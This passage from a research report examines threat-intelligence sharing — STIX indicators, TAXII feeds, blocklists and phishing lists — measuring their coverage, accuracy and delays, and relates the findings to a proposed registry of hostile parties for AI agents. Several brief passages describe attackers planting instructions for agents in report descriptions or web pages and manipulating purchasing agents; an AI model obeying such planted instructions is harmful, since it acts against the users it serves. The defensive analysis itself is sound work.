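  "revoked": false
}
```

Each indicator has a permanent `id` and a `created_by_ref` field that points to a separate object describing the producer. To update the indicator, the producer republishes it with the same `id` and a later `modified` time, so recipients know which version to keep.

The `pattern` is the condition that a recipient's software looks for, in this case any contact with one domain. A pattern can also combine conditions, such as a visit to a domain followed within five minutes by the download of a particular file. The `pattern_type` names the language the pattern is written in, which can be STIX's own, as here, or that of a common detection tool.

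The next two fields set the period in which the pattern is a useful sign of the threat. Only `valid_from` is required, and an indicator without `valid_until` has no end date. Here the producer expects the warning to be out of date after two weeks, perhaps because phishing sites seldom last longer.

The `confidence` field records how sure the producer is, as a number from 0 to 100. The standard includes a table for translating the number into words, in which 80 counts as high. If the field is missing, the recipient has to decide how to treat the warning.

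A producer who discovers a mistake in an indicator sets `revoked` to true. Revocation is permanent, so reinstating the indicator means issuing a new one with a new `id`. Only the original producer may revoke or revise an indicator, so the owner of a wrongly listed domain has to persuade that producer, much as the owner of a blocked mail server has to persuade the list's operator. Others who disagree with an indicator can publish a separate "opinion" object, which rates it on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

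### Recording a sighting

Suppose that a second company finds visits to the same domain in its own logs. Instead of issuing a duplicate indicator, it can publish a sighting:

```json
{
  "type": "sighting",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "sighting--a64e0d17-5c3b-4f92-8e70-1b9d2c7f4a36",
  "created_by_ref": "identity--c58f2e04-96ab-4d71-a3c9-7e10b4d6f285",
  "created": "2026-11-05T11:00:00.000Z",
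  "modified": "2026-11-05T11:00:00.000Z",
  "sighting_of_ref": "indicator--3f1c9a52-7b0e-4d86-9a41-5c2e8f60b7d1",
  "first_seen": "2026-11-03T14:00:00Z",
  "last_seen": "2026-11-05T10:15:00Z",
  "count": 12
}
```

`sighting_of_ref` links the sighting to the indicator, and the other fields record 12 visits over about two days. The company can also say where it saw them, or set the count to zero to report that it looked and found nothing.

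Sightings would be valuable in a registry for agents because they show that a threat is still active and let a recipient distinguish an accusation by one party from one that several others have confirmed. Twelve sightings from one company are weaker evidence than one sighting from each of twelve unconnected companies, so recipients also need to know who reported each one.

### Fetching both from a TAXII collection

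A TAXII server stores objects in collections, which are a little like folders with separate permissions. An ISAC might keep one collection for all its members and another for a small working group. The client logs in over an encrypted web connection and asks for the collections it may use. For each one, the server replies with an identifier, a title, and whether the client can read from it or write to it. The client can then request recent indicators and sightings together:

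```
GET /api1/collections/<collection id>/objects/
    ?match[type]=indicator,sighting
    &added_after=2026-11-05T00:00:00Z
```

The server returns a batch of objects added to the collection after that time. If there are too many for one reply, it includes a marker that the client sends back to get the next batch. The client saves the time the server added the last object and starts from there on its next request. A client with write permission can contribute a sighting of its own by sending the object to the same address.

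The recipient's software must match sightings to indicators, replace old versions, drop expired entries and stop acting on revoked ones. A program that copies every domain into a firewall and ignores the other fields will keep blocking a domain long after the producer has withdrawn the warning.

A client that checks the server once an hour receives a new indicator half an hour late on average. In exchange it keeps its searches private, as a mail server does when it downloads a whole DNSBL.

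### What ten public sources contained

Jin and colleagues studied how people use STIX in practice. They found 84 services connected with it, but most were defunct, closed to outsiders, available only for payment, or used STIX without publishing STIX data. From the remaining ten public sources, they collected 10.4 million objects dated between October 2014 and April 2023, or about 6.4 million after removing duplicates. They did not study private exchanges such as those within ISACs, where vetted members and paid analysts may do better.

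On average, 38% of a source's objects duplicated others from the same source, while only 4% duplicated objects from a different one. Two services supplied most of the data, and one of them, Hail a TAXII, stopped publishing in June 2022. Before deduplication, about 70% of the objects were still in STIX 1.

STIX can describe an attacker's identity, methods and campaigns, but more than 90% of the public data consisted of malware signatures (file hashes) and URLs. Such data is easy to produce in bulk. One family of ransomware generated a new variant every 15 seconds, and each changed file has a new hash. The public data averaged 2,063 unique objects a day, while the testing institute AV-TEST registers 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs daily. The public data was small by comparison, but the two figures don't measure its coverage, since many of those programs are slight variations on one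 another.

Of 3.8 million STIX 1 indicators, only 3,482 (0.09%) contained a ready-made rule for detecting an attack. In STIX 2, every indicator has a pattern that software can test, but most of those patterns were still simple. A pattern that matches one file hash, for example, fails as soon as the attacker alters the file.

### Errors in the entries

About 19% of the roughly 1,400 objects that should have named a threat actor (a person or group behind attacks) instead named a piece of malware or a technique. The error affected a tiny share of the data, but it was in the part that described who was responsible. Around 60% of the malware names matched nothing in three standard reference collections. Many producers used their own naming schemes, and some misspelled names, writing "Wancry" for the ransomware WannaCry, for example.

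Jin and colleagues also compared the entries with 4,042 reports by security companies. Where both covered the same indicator, STIX 1 entries named the right threat actor 90% of the time and STIX 2 entries 46%. STIX 2 entries named the right malware 5% of the time. Differences in naming may explain part of this gap, but the newer format didn't make the content more accurate.

The identifiers themselves were more reliable, at least for URLs and files. The researchers looked up about 673,000 of them on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and web addresses with dozens of security products. 97% of the URLs and 98% of the files that VirusTotal had on record were flagged by at least one product, compared with only 51% of the IP addresses and 40% of the domains. The researchers caution that the rest may be threats that VirusTotal missed. Many may also be stale, because an attacker often uses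 an IP address only briefly before somebody else gets it.

Much of the good result comes from PhishTank, where volunteers report and check phishing sites. It supplied 87% of the URLs, and VirusTotal confirmed 99.8% of these, compared with 78% of the URLs with no named producer. The researchers take this as evidence that named producers are more accurate, and recommend that producers sign their entries and that somebody track each one's record. The recommendation is sensible, but the comparison is between PhishTank and everybody else, since the only other named producer in the test supplied just 15 IP addresses, of which VirusTotal confirmed one.

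### Prompt URLs and late files

Jin and colleagues measured the speed of STIX sharing by comparing each indicator's date with the date the same item first appeared on a scanning service. About 72% of URLs were in STIX data no later than the day they reached VirusTotal. For HybridAnalysis, a smaller service, the figure was 88%. File hashes appeared in STIX data much later than on VirusTotal, and IP addresses appeared later than on HybridAnalysis.

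The researchers followed in detail Mirai, which took over cameras, routers and other household devices, and WannaCry, which locked computers around the world in 2017. Only two of the ten sources ever listed the first known samples. The table gives the delay in days after each sample first reached VirusTotal, with an average for the later variants.

| Source | Mirai, first sample | Mirai, variants | WannaCry, first sample | WannaCry, variants |
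|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlienVault OTX | 55 | 10 | 96 | 30 |
| IBM X-Force Exchange | 43 | 30 | 109 | 50 |

A three-month-old hash helps someone investigate a past infection but does little to prevent a new one. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which 54% of malware samples were active for only 24 hours.

The paper also states that producers share STIX data two to four days after an incident, but it acknowledges that the evidence for this encouraging figure is weak. A statistical test of daily totals found that a rise in reports on the malware reference site Malpedia tended to precede a rise in new STIX objects by that interval. The test doesn't follow any individual threat from its discovery to its appearance in STIX data.

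A company that finds and applies its own indicators can act much faster than organisations that pass them to one another. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, Amazon runs tens of thousands of decoy machines and uses the information they gather about attackers to update protections for its cloud customers within 30 minutes. The developer of a widely used agent could protect its own users in the same way, then share the indicators with competitors.

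### Empty fields

Jin and colleagues checked the 2.3 million STIX 2 indicators for each field that would help a recipient judge them, and found that these fields were mostly missing.

| Field | What it tells the recipient | Share of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| `pattern` | What to look for | 100% |
| `valid_from` | When the warning starts | 100% |
| `name` | A title for human readers | Almost 100% |
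| `description` | An explanation for human readers | 93% |
| `indicator_types` | What kind of threat it is | 17% |
| `created_by_ref` | Who produced it | 10% |
| `object_marking_refs` | Limits on sharing, such as a Traffic Light label | 4% |
| `revoked` | Whether the producer has withdrawn it | 3% |
| `valid_until` | When the warning ends | 1.4% |

The table omits `confidence` because it isn't among the 18 fields that the researchers found in use. In STIX 1, 34% of indicators included a statement of confidence and 51% included the producer's name. The data for the two versions came partly from different sources, so the new format may not have caused the decline.

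Some of the gaps are harmless. Public data rarely needs limits on sharing, and a missing `revoked` field means that the producer hasn't withdrawn the entry. But almost 99% of indicators had no end date and at most 3% had been withdrawn, so a recipient that follows the standard literally would keep blocking nearly all of these addresses and domains indefinitely, including any that have since passed to innocent owners.

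Sightings were even rarer, at 1,273 in the STIX 2 data, or about one for every 1,840 indicators. Recipients could therefore seldom tell whether anyone else had seen the same threat. None of the sources published any opinion objects, although the standard provides them for this kind of disagreement.

More than nine in ten indicators had a description, but producers wrote for human readers and skipped the fields meant for machines. Among the STIX 2 indicators that described a method of attack, 98% did so only in free text. This is less of a handicap now, because an AI agent can read free text far better than the software of 2023 could. But letting agents read free text also creates a new risk, because an attacker who can file a report could hide instructions to the agent in its description.

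A standard format ensures that different programs can read an entry and that its compulsory fields contain something, but reporters can still leave the optional fields blank. Jin and colleagues found that sources described even the same threat with different fields, probably because each source's web form had its own options and defaults. The designers of a registry could use defaults to have the form fill in an end date unless the reporter chooses another. Making fields compulsory is a cruder remedy, because a reporter in a hurry can enter a confidence of 50 every time.

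## How much of the threat do shared lists cover?

Estimates of how much of a threat shared lists cover range from under 2% to over 90%, partly because some researchers count attackers' addresses while others count messages or whole attacks.

### Email blocklists

*Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* (Ramachandran and Feamster, 2006) analysed more than 10 million messages sent to a domain used only as a spam trap. As each message arrived, the mail server looked up the sender on eight DNSBLs. About 80% of the spam came from addresses on at least one list, and more than half from addresses on two or more. SpamCop, the most inclusive of the eight, listed the senders of only about half the spam.

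*An Empirical Study of Spam Traffic and the Use of DNS Black Lists* (Jung and Sit, 2004) had also arrived at 80%. According to Ramachandran and Feamster, however, it counted addresses instead of messages and checked them against the lists two months after recording the traffic. An address listed in the meantime therefore counted as covered, even if its spam had got through on the day.

The lists' coverage averaged 80%, but it was worst for the spammers who took the most trouble to hide. These spammers announced routes to blocks of internet addresses, often stolen ones, and withdrew the routes soon after sending their spam. Half of these addresses were on none of the eight lists.

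Newer figures for email are scarce. *Are you using the most effective Spamhaus DNS Blocklist service?* (Miller, 2022) cites Virus Bulletin tests in which Spamhaus's older public DNSBL service caught 72.22% of spam and its newer service caught 99.54%. Miller was writing on Spamhaus's own blog to persuade readers to switch, though the tester was independent. Virus Bulletin's report for the second quarter of 2026, *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026), covers ten complete email security products and one open-source product, but no standalone blocklist. It omits half of the products tested because their makers chose to keep the results private.

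### Feeds of attacking addresses

Feeds that list other kinds of attacker have much lower coverage. The main evidence is *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019), which compared 47 feeds of IP addresses and 8 feeds of file hashes, collected every hour from December 2017 to July 2018. The feeds came from public blocklists, paid services and Facebook's ThreatExchange, a closed platform where hundreds of organisations shared data.

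The researchers sorted the IP feeds into six categories and compared them within each one, because a feed of spammers wouldn't be expected to list the same addresses as a feed of password guessers. Most indicators still appeared in only one feed. The share was 73% for scanning (probing many machines in search of a way in), 88% for password guessing, and over 97% for malware, botnets, exploits and spam. The same feeds overlapped just as little in 2016.

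Small feeds weren't simply subsets of large ones, either. Facebook's feed of 944,000 file hashes shared almost no entries with the other seven. Some of this separation is natural, since one hash feed tracked the malware family Emotet and another tracked Zeus, but even the general feeds hardly overlapped.

Li and colleagues measured coverage directly with a network telescope, a block of unused addresses that records unsolicited traffic. Theirs had over 16 million addresses, so anyone scanning the internet at random was likely to hit it. They counted an outside address as a scanner if it contacted at least 25 of the telescope's addresses on the same port within five minutes. Between January and March 2018 they found 20.7 million scanners. The scanning feeds together contained 425,286 addresses. The telescope had recorded 363,799 of these, so the feeds covered only 1.7% of the scanners.

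This figure makes the feeds look a little worse than they are. An infected home device can change its IP address several times in three months and count as a new scanner each time, and a feed's operator may not care about a scanner that probes only 25 addresses. But even among scanners that contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds covered only about 10%.

Coverage also varies between networks. *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness* (Deri and Fusco, 2023) checked six free lists against the scanners that visited an Italian service provider and a university in northern Europe. It counted an outside address as a scanner if it contacted at least 128 unused addresses in a day, a threshold that made false positives unlikely. The table shows one-week averages for the three lists that did best.

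| List | Addresses on the list | Share of the provider's scanners | Share of the university's scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratosphere | 14,518 | 50.5% | 14.6% |
| Emerging Threats | 16.4 million | 13.6% | 4.8% |
| DShield | 7,936 | 11.3% | 4.5% |
| All three together | 16.4 million | 50.9% | 14.7% |

Emerging Threats lists whole networks, so it contains over a thousand times as many addresses as Stratosphere, but it matched only about a quarter as many of the provider's scanners. The best list covered half of the scanners at one site and a seventh at the other, and the paper doesn't establish why. An operator who measured a registry's coverage among shopping agents could be just as wrong to assume the same coverage among coding agents.

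### What expensive feeds add

Free and cheap lists might simply be bad. The leading commercial vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year for their own research on attackers, and their contracts forbid customers to share the data. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues gained access for *A different cup of TI?* (2020) when one of them became an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two of these vendors.

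Both vendors said they tracked the same 22 threat actors, although they often used different names, which had to be matched first. In six years of indicators, an average of 2.8% of the IP addresses, 4.0% of the domains and 2.5% of the file hashes for each actor appeared in both feeds. The highest overlap for any actor was 21%, for IP addresses. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, the second vendor published it about a month after the first on average, though this figure is based on only 44 indicators.

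Four free lists didn't fill the gap. They contained about 188,000 addresses, of which one vendor had 3 and the other had 10.

The comparison left out indicators that the vendors published separately from their reports, and topics that the organisation hadn't paid for. But the researchers were generous in other ways, such as treating an indicator as valid for 360 days, which gave the second vendor almost a year to publish it too.

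Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals about why their organisations paid for such feeds. Thirteen used the feeds to detect attacks, but the group most valued help in understanding an attack, which all 14 mentioned. Eight mentioned being able to ask the vendor's analysts questions, and only three mentioned the price. The interviewees preferred small, selective feeds because every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and they worried much less about what such feeds left out. One said that a commercial source had negative value because most of its alarms were false.

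Few buyers tried to measure what they were getting. One exception was a bank that asked four vendors what they knew about an advanced group that had attacked it. One vendor knew nothing, and another gave an explanation that the bank's own data contradicted. The other two were right, and the bank chose them after a few more similar tests.

The researchers interviewed only people whose organisations had bought a feed, so the interviews show what satisfied customers value. Agents would have different priorities. Software can check a million entries as easily as a hundred, so a registry could be large and still usable, but a false warning could do an agent's user considerable harm.

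### Estimating the total from two lists

Low overlap between lists may mean that each contains a small sample of a huge number of threats, so all of them miss most threats. Or it may mean that each covers a different kind of threat well, so using several lists would give good protection.

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish, seems to offer a way to estimate how much of the threat shared lists cover. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. If 30% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about 30% of the fish in the lake.

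With lists, let *a* and *b* be the number of entries on each, *m* the number on both, and *N* the unknown total. The share of the second list that is also on the first, *m*/*b*, is an estimate of the first list's coverage, *a*/*N*. Setting the two equal gives:

N = ab/m

For the scanners, *a* is the telescope's 20,674,149 addresses, *b* is the feeds' 425,286 and *m* is the 363,799 found in both. The estimated total is 24.2 million, of which the feeds contain 1.8%.

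The same calculation works for the two commercial vendors. In five months of 2018, the smaller feed had about 340 indicators and the larger about 3,400, with 44 in common, which gives a total of about 26,000. Together, the two feeds cost several hundred thousand dollars a year and would contain only 14% of that total.

But the formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a threat on one list is no more or less likely than any other threat to be on the other list. The invented examples below show what happens when they aren't. In each, the true number of hostile parties is 1,000.

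| How the lists find hostile parties | List A | List B | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each finds a random 40% | 400 | 400 | 160 | 1,000 |
| Both find conspicuous parties more easily | 170 | 170 | 73 | 396 |
| Each specialises in a different kind | 410 | 410 | 16 | 10,506 |

In the second row, 100 of the parties are conspicuous and 900 are discreet. Each list finds 80% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the discreet ones. The lists overlap heavily because they find the same easy cases, so the formula gives less than half of the true total. This makes each list's coverage of the threat appear to be 43% when it is 17%.

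In the third row, half the parties plant instructions in web pages and half are dishonest sellers. List A finds 80% of the first kind and 2% of the second, and list B does the reverse. Only 4% of each list is on the other, much as with the commercial vendors, so the formula overestimates the total number of parties more than tenfold. It puts the lists' combined coverage at 8% of the threat, when they actually cover 80%.

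Overlap alone therefore can't decide between the two explanations. The scanner estimate probably errs in the direction of the second row, because large scanners are more likely to reach both the telescope and the feeds' sensors. If so, the real total is above 24.2 million and the feeds' coverage is lower than estimated. The direction of the error is unclear for the commercial vendors. They claimed to follow the same actors, but each learns a lot from its own customers' networks, and those customers may attract different attacks.

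### Different sensors record different attackers

The telescope data show that the feeds miss most of the scanning threat. Deri and Fusco's results support this. Adding two lists to their best one raised coverage by less than half a percentage point, so the added lists caught few scanners that the best one missed.

For other threats, the second explanation is at least partly right. *The Age of DDoScovery* (2024) compared two ways of detecting denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. Telescopes pick up the stray replies that a victim sends when attackers fake random sender addresses. The honeypots in the study are decoy machines that pose as servers attackers misuse to amplify their traffic. Telescopes recorded 32% of the targets in the combined data and honeypots recorded 69%, but only 1.6% appeared in both, largely because of this technical difference. A capture-recapture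 estimate would be about 14 times the number of targets the two methods found between them, but it would be meaningless because each method can detect almost none of the attacks that the other detects.

Li and colleagues cite research by Thomas and colleagues (2016), who pooled abuse records from six Google services and found little overlap among them, even though one company runs them all. A developer who offers both a shopping agent and a coding agent might likewise find that different parties attack each one.

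Coverage also depends on where spam is observed. Ramachandran and Feamster had a list of 117,268 computers infected with Bobax, a worm that sends spam. Only 4,693 of them, or 4%, sent anything to the researchers' domain in 18 months. About 85% of all addresses that spammed the domain sent it fewer than ten messages. A single recipient therefore has little chance of learning about a sender before its spam arrives, which is a good argument for sharing reports between recipients.

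Operators may also disagree about what counts as malicious. *Dismantling Common Internet Services for Ad-Malware Detection*, a 2024 paper on advertisements that spread malware, tested 1.2 million domains against the filtering services of Cisco, Quad9 and Cloudflare. About 5,700 of the domains (0.47%) were blocked by at least one service, but only seven were blocked by all three. The paper concludes that the providers differ on what to label malicious. Operators of agent registries would probably disagree even more, especially about sellers who exaggerate.

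Coverage looks much better when researchers count attacks instead of addresses. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) examines 54 confirmed attacks on power companies, hospitals and other critical services between 2010 and 2024. It checks which of ten types of public source had published something connected with each attack, such as the malware or the software flaw involved. Research by leading security companies covered 77.8% of the attacks, and the other types covered between 5.6% and 27.8%. The best pair of source types together covered 92.6%.

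These percentages are too high to apply to attacks in general. The researchers included an attack only if a public source had published a relevant signal by the day it happened, so using every source guaranteed full coverage. They also counted signals published after the attack, and they chose the best pair using the same 54 attacks on which they measured its coverage. The comparison between sources is still useful. Adding a second type raised coverage by 15 percentage points, far more than Deri and Fusco gained by combining similar lists. Three types picked at random covered about 57% on average, compared with 96.3% for the best three. A registry would likewise gain more from reporters whose agents do different jobs than from many copies of the same shopping agent.

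The study also shows why the unit of measurement matters. An attacker may use hundreds of addresses, and a defender who recognises one of them may be able to stop the attack. A registry that listed 2% of hostile parties' addresses could in principle warn most of the agents that deal with those parties, if each party used at least one listed address every time. But a party that uses a new address for each victim could be listed many times without any agent receiving a warning.

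### Which hostile parties would a registry find?

The more agents a party exploits, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. If each exploited agent independently notices and reports the party with probability *r*, the probability of at least one report after *n* victims is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. The table uses an invented value of 1% for *r*.

| Agents exploited | Probability of at least one report |
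|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

On average, the hundredth victim is the first to report. A party that tries to exploit 1,000 agents would usually be listed early enough for the registry to protect most of them, while one that stops at ten would probably never be listed. Similarly, in the telescope data, the feeds covered under 2% of all scanners but about 10% of the larger ones.

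This bias towards large attackers is less of a problem than it sounds. Suppose that 10 parties exploit 1,000 agents each and 990 parties exploit 10 each. At the same reporting rate, the registry would eventually list all of the large parties and about 95 of the small ones. It would cover only about 10% of hostile parties, but those parties would account for 55% of the exploited agents. Email blocklists also show higher coverage when it is measured by spam messages instead of spammers' addresses, and messages are the better measure for a user who wants to avoid spam.

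When attackers exploit many targets, a registry may also be able to warn some agents before the attackers reach them. In Deri and Fusco's data, 67% of the scanners that visited the university had also visited the service provider within a day. Each site could have warned the other about many of these scanners, but only if the warnings arrived within hours.

The bias is more serious when a party chooses a few valuable victims. Someone who manipulates one company's purchasing agent into a bad contract may gain more than a seller who takes $20 from each of 1,000 shoppers, but would be reported at most once. Decoy agents wouldn't help much, because an attacker who researches a target has no reason to approach a decoy. The best evidence may be in the victim's own records. Li and colleagues found that Facebook's feeds often contained threats before the telescope or VirusTotal had recorded them,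 and suggested that attackers were targeting Facebook and its partners specifically.

An agent with a lot at stake should therefore put little weight on a counterparty's absence from the registry. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 parties are hostile, or 1%. If the registry lists 10 of the hostile parties and no innocent ones, 90 of the 9,990 unlisted parties are hostile, or about 0.9%.

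## How quickly do lists add and drop entries?

A list can protect only those who consult it after the operator has added the attacker. Suppose a spammer starts sending at midnight. The delay before a mail server refuses the spam has five parts, shown here with invented times.

1. *Detection:* a recipient recognises the message as spam at 2:00.
2. *Report:* the evidence reaches the list's operator at 3:00.
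3. *Checking:* the operator confirms the report at 5:00.
4. *Publication:* the operator adds the address to the list at 5:30.
5. *Refresh:* at 6:00 the mail server downloads a new copy of the list, or its saved reply expires and it asks again.

The total delay is six hours. An operator that runs its own spam traps can skip the report, but the other steps remain.

### A simple model of delay

Suppose that victims arrive at a constant rate over a campaign of length *T*, and that protection starts after a delay *d*. By then a share *d*/*T* of the victims have already met the attacker, so the list protects at most

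1 − *d*/*T*

of them, or nobody if *d* is longer than *T*. For a spam run that lasts a day, a six-hour delay leaves 1 − 6/24, or 75%. The same list would be useless against an attacker who exploits AI agents for ten minutes and then stops. To protect half of those agents, all five steps would have to fit into five minutes.

| Delay | Protected in a 24-hour campaign | Protected in a ten-minute campaign |
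|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.9% | 90% |
| 5 minutes | 99.7% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 96% | 0% |
| 6 hours | 75% | 0% |
| 24 hours | 0% | 0% |

These figures are upper limits because they hold only if every potential victim consults the list and the attacker eventually appears on it. If the list covers only 60% of such attackers, and each is listed six hours into a day-long campaign, it could stop at most 45% of the attacks (60% × 75%).

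The ten-minute campaign is hypothetical, but an attacker could send the same offer to thousands of agents at once, and they would answer within seconds or minutes. Other attacks on agents are much slower. A planted instruction can stay on a web page for months, and the malicious version of postmark-mcp went nine days without an entry in a public database. A registry that took an hour to list a new party could help a lot against these slow attacks.

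### Scanners and infected computers

In their comparison of threat feeds with a network telescope, Li and colleagues also measured how long each feed took to list a scanner after the telescope detected it. The median delay was one to three days for most scanning feeds and almost nine days for the slowest. A feed with a two-day delay protects at most 71% of the targets of a scanner that is active for a week, and none of the targets of a scanner that stops after a day.

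The true delays were probably somewhat longer. Every feed listed at least 2% of its scanners before the telescope recorded them, so the telescope sometimes missed the start of an attack. The medians also cover only the small minority of scanners that the feeds listed.

Delays varied far more among feeds of malicious files. Three had a median delay of zero compared with VirusTotal, the file-scanning service, but a quarter of the entries in the slowest feed were at least 1,680 days late. Public STIX data on malware was also often weeks or months late.

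Li and colleagues found that large feeds weren't consistently faster than small ones, and that feeds built from users' reports weren't consistently slower than feeds whose operators collected their own data. Of the feeds that tracked password guessing, the fastest and the slowest both came from the same crowdsourced service. They also found no correlation between a feed's speed and its accuracy. These results are encouraging for a registry that would depend on reports from agents, but they don't show that an operator could speed up its checks without making more mistakes.

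*Can DNS-based blacklists keep up with bots* (Ramachandran, Dagon and Feamster, 2006) is the classic work on how quickly email blocklists add entries. Bots are infected computers that send spam on an attacker's orders, and each may send it only briefly. According to a blogger's summary, *Can DNS Blacklists keep up with Bots* (2007), mail servers at many different domains had looked up about 10% of the bots, but only 5% of those were on the blocklist. A later study cited by Li and colleagues found that 20% of spammers were still unlisted after 30 days. Both results are nearly two decades old, and the first is a snapshot that doesn't show how long the listed bots took to appear.

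Blocklist operators could have used lookups as a warning. If mail servers at hundreds of domains look up an address that none of them looked up the day before, its owner has probably started a mass mailing. The operator of an agent registry could likewise start checking an unknown seller as soon as many agents looked it up, before any victim complained. This would work only if agents sent their queries to the operator instead of searching a private copy of the registry.

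In *Revealing Botnet Membership Using DNSBL Counter-Intelligence*, Ramachandran, Feamster and Dagon (2006) observed that people who control bots query DNSBLs to find out whether their own machines are listed, and proposed using these queries to identify bots. A hostile seller that queried a registry would likewise learn within minutes that it had been listed and needed to change its name.

### How phishing outruns the lists

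Researchers can measure listing delays best for phishing, because they can sometimes observe both the victims and the lists. *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists* (Sheng, Wardman and colleagues, 2009) tested blocklists on 191 phishing sites that were less than 30 minutes old. Most blocklists caught under 20% of the sites at first, and 47% to 83% after 12 hours. But 63% of the campaigns lasted less than two hours, so many of the later listings came after the attack was over.

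*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to count phishing victims as they arrive. Many phishing pages load images or other files from the website they imitate, so the imitated company can see the visits in its logs. The researchers used this method at a large financial company and recorded about 4.8 million visits by its customers to phishing pages in the year ending September 2019. The method could track about 39% of the known phishing sites that targeted the company.

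The average phishing campaign lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last, and anti-phishing organisations detected it 8 hours and 44 minutes after the first visit. If victims had arrived at a constant rate, 41% of them would have visited by then, but 63% had. The simple model is therefore too optimistic for phishing, because victims arrive disproportionately early. A more general version replaces *d*/*T* with the share of victims who have arrived by time *d*.

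Protection also increased gradually. Web browsers warn users about pages on their built-in blocklists, and the researchers estimated the effect of these warnings by comparing victims whose browsers had them with victims overall. One hour after detection, attacks were still about 72% as effective as before, falling to 44% after two hours and under 10% after about seven.

These averages obscure a few very large attacks. The top 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims, and some stayed online for as long as nine months. A nine-hour delay would hardly matter in a nine-month campaign, but these attackers were also skilled at hiding their pages from automated checks, so whether a list catches the page at all matters more than how quickly it does.

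A late listing can still help people who have already visited a listed site. Fraudulent transactions followed the victim's visit by 5.2 days on average, and 96% happened within two weeks. The researchers' system could identify affected customers, which let the company secure their accounts. A registry for agents could similarly announce each new entry to agents that had recently dealt with the party. Their users might then have time to cancel a payment or change a password, if the agents had kept a record of their counterparties.

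### How long checking takes

Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020), in *PhishTime*, isolated the later steps by building their own harmless phishing pages, which imitated PayPal with its permission. They reported most of them directly to the main anti-phishing organisations, then watched for browser warnings. Detection and reporting took no time, so almost all of the delay came from checking, publication and refresh. The table shows results for Google's and Microsoft's lists on desktop computers in 2019, averaged over several rounds.

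| Type of page | Google: share listed | Google: median delay | Microsoft: share listed | Microsoft: median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt to hide | 93% | 57 minutes | 93% | 2 hours 48 minutes |
| Hidden from some visitors and reached through a bit.ly link | 86% | 2 hours 58 minutes | 88% | 12 hours 45 minutes |
| Phishing content appears only after a mouse movement | 0% | Never listed | 0% | Never listed |

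Before listing a page, these services normally inspect it with a program called a crawler. Attackers exploit this by showing the crawler an innocent page. Even a common shortened link tripled Google's delay in listing a page when the page also used simple filters, and a page that waited for a human movement escaped both lists.

Refreshing the browser's local copy of the list took little time by comparison. Firefox showed warnings from Google's list about ten minutes later than Chrome, probably because it updated its copy on a different schedule. In December 2019 Google introduced live lookups for Chrome users who opted in, and said these saved up to 30 minutes.

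Oest and colleagues also tested whether better reports would help. They reported one set of pages to Google by web address alone and another through a browser extension that can submit evidence such as a screenshot. Within a day, Google listed 20% of the first set and 91% of the second. The evidence didn't speed up the earliest decisions. The first listing took 20 minutes with a bare address and 50 minutes with evidence, and Google had listed similar shares of both sets after about five hours. But the evidence led Google to list many pages that it would otherwise have passed as harmless. The researchers ran this comparison only once.

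### Newer figures from domain registrations

More recent studies cover many more sites, but they measure detection time from the domain's registration. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) covers about 690,000 phishing domains seen between July 2021 and October 2024. The median time to detection was 16.3 days for domains that attackers had registered themselves and 86 days for legitimate domains they had hijacked, though the second figure includes time when the honest owner was using the domain. Detection time also varied by the brand imitated, with a median of 1.4 days for the US Postal Service and 440 days for Microsoft.

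*A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) analysed 1.52 million malicious domains that first appeared on VirusTotal between January and May 2026. Among domains it attributed to attackers, the median time from registration to first appearance was 60 days. About 7% appeared within a day and 30% within a week.

Lim and colleagues treat this interval as slow detection by defenders, while Mashood and Nabeel treat it as rapid use by attackers. It includes both the time a domain sat unused and the time attackers used it undetected, and neither paper can separate the two. If an attacker buys a domain in January, starts phishing in March and is caught an hour later, the domain counts as about two months in the average. The newer studies therefore can't show whether detection has become faster than the nine hours after the first victim that Oest and colleagues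 measured.

Lim and colleagues found that four phishing lists added domains a median of 2.3 to 4.4 days after the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that pools reports from its members, did. This suggests that sharing between lists could save days, but the comparison may exaggerate the gap. The researchers collected APWG's data from July 2021 and the other lists only from the end of May 2024, so a domain that another list had added years earlier might appear to have been added late.

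### When entries expire

Operators use very different rules for removing entries. Most of the examples in the table come from Li and colleagues, who followed the feeds for almost eight months. The Spamhaus rule comes from Spamhaus' *Our Datasets*.

| List | How long entries last |
|---|---|
| AlienVault feed of scanners | 90 days, extended after a new sighting |
| Abuse.ch feed of ransomware addresses | 30 days, extended after a new sighting |
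| Zeus list of malware servers | Under 6 days for more than 70% of entries |
| Feodo list of malware servers | The whole study for more than 99% of entries |
| Feeds of malicious file hashes | Indefinitely |
| Spamhaus list of botnet controllers | Until a check finds them inactive, with several checks a day |

Permanent entries make sense for file hashes, because the file behind a hash never becomes harmless. But an IP address can pass to another customer, and the owner of a hijacked website can regain control of it. A registry for agents could permanently list the hash of a malicious version of a tool, but entries for domains and sellers' accounts would need end dates.

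Expiry rules also affect a list's size, because a list that keeps entries longer grows larger even if it adds them at the same rate. AlienVault's scanner feed and a paid one each gained about 1,360 addresses a day, but on an average day AlienVault's contained 128,821 addresses and the paid one 8,756. Dividing each feed's size by its daily additions gives an average stay of about 95 days for AlienVault and six days for the paid feed.

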